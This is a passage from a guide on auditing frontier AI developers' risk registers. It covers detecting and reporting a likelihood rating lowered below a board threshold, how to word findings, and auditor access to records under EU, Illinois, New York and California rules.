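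Failing several tests makes it more likely that an owner deliberately set the likelihood below the threshold, but less so than it may seem. A careless owner who writes down no reasons will fail on version history, break-even likelihood and reference class together. A gap that appears only where a low estimate brings an advantage, or a cluster of estimates that moves with the threshold, is harder to explain by carelessness. But even these patterns could come from an owner who sincerely believes the convenient figure, as the banking studies suggest many people do.

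To establish intent, the auditor needs evidence of what the owner knew. This could be a spreadsheet that calculates the likelihood needed for a score of 10, a second set of estimates that the owner kept private, or an instruction to write "anything under 20%". A message such as "Can we get D below 12?" is ambiguous, because the manager who sent it may be asking for better safeguards.

Employees may know things that aren't in the files. Illinois will require large developers to give staff who assess catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers and breaches of the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the person who reports gets monthly updates, and officers and directors get quarterly summaries. Someone whose manager pressed them to lower a likelihood could use this channel if they believed the change hid a serious danger or broke the law.

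The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Sincerity alone therefore doesn't excuse an unreasonable estimate. It is unclear whether a score in an internal register counts as a "statement". The argument that it does would be stronger if the developer had repeated the estimate in a public report or in a summary to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

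### How to word the finding

A finding should keep what the auditor saw apart from what it implies, and should admit what remains unknown. For D, it could read:

> Entry D's likelihood rating fell from 3 to 2 between the 3 March draft and the 2 April version, which the team sent for release approval. This lowered its score from 15 to 10, below the board's threshold of 12. The team gave us no evidence from between those dates that would explain the change, and we did not establish the reason for it. The team's current evidence does not rule out a likelihood of 20% a year, which would send D to the board. D should go to the board now, and its owner should document the basis for the rating by 30 April.

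The auditor can recommend that the board see D without proving a motive. "The owner manipulated the score" would be an unproven accusation and would start an argument about the owner's character when the urgent question is how dangerous the agent is. "We found no evidence of manipulation" can mislead readers into thinking that the auditor investigated and cleared the owner, even if nobody read any messages. An auditor who writes it should also state what they searched.

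An auditor could report the result of the sign test this way: "Owners' estimates were lower than the panel's for 10 of 12 catastrophic entries. If neither side tended to be lower, the owners' estimates would be lower for 10 or more entries about 2% of the time." This does not mean there is a 98% chance that the owners were biased, because the calculation assumes that they were not.

The owner should be able to reply before the report is final, and the report should include the reply. It is better to refer any suspected falsification to separate investigators and correct the score without waiting for their findings. Otherwise D might stay off the board's agenda for months while lawyers argue about the evidence.

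### Which records auditors can see

All seven tests need records that outsiders normally don't see. In Europe, the EU's AI Office has the strongest legal access to them. Under Measure 10.1 of the European Commission's Code, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of each model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give them to the AI Office on request. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments.

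This is of limited help with version history, because the Code attaches the ten-year period to the list of model records and doesn't repeat it for key decisions. Signatories may also wait for a request before compiling those decisions in one place. The Code requires a version number, a date and an explanation of the change for updates to a safety framework or model report, but not for drafts of a risk register. A developer could therefore comply and still be unable to show the auditor D's first draft.

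Measure 10.1 gives private auditors no right of access. The Code does expect signatories to assign someone to check their risk management and report to the board or a similar body, with support from internal audit and, where appropriate, from outside. Whoever has that job should get adequate resources, including access to information, so an internal auditor could reasonably ask for the register and its drafts. The Code also gives independent evaluators access to models and past test results, but their job is to test the model, not the developer's paperwork.

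In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers. Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

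The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" to check compliance with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. The Act doesn't mention risk registers, but there are two good arguments that these materials include them. First, the same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor can hardly tell whether a public statement is misleading without comparing it with the developer's internal estimates. Second, the auditor must write a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and the rule that decides which risks reach the board is an important control. A developer might answer that its framework sets thresholds for capabilities and never uses register scores. If it refused access for that reason, the auditor could at least record the refusal, because the report has to describe the information reviewed.

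To protect trade secrets and security, developers may require the auditor to read documents on their premises, and may limit note-taking and copying. An auditor can check break-even likelihoods and safeguard credit under those conditions. Blind re-scoring would be harder, because the panel would have to travel to the developer's office or work from descriptions the developer had approved. For the pile-up test, the auditor needs only a count of entries at each rating. This count reveals very little, so the auditor should ask to take it off the premises.

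The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but there may be few for likelihood scores. Ziosi and colleagues find that new safety practices at frontier developers often don't align with established risk management. The first auditors will probably have to choose their own tests, and they should do so before they see the scores.

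New York and California don't require independent audits. A new state office will enforce New York's law. A research centre at Binghamton University will help that office review developers' safety frameworks and will evaluate AI systems itself, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A reviewer who has only the framework can see any escalation rule the developer has published, but not the scores.

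California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws from September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register and keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. The governor has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, and the order raises the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside frontier companies. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California also published recommendations for further legislation on 18 November, including continuing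 oversight of developers. According to Tam, some bills before Congress would require independent audits.

Until the Illinois audits begin, a private auditor's access to a register will mostly depend on the contract with the developer. The contract should give the auditor the current version, saved drafts, the evidence behind each estimate, and permission to show entries to a panel without their scores. It should also require the developer to stop deleting old drafts from the day it signs.
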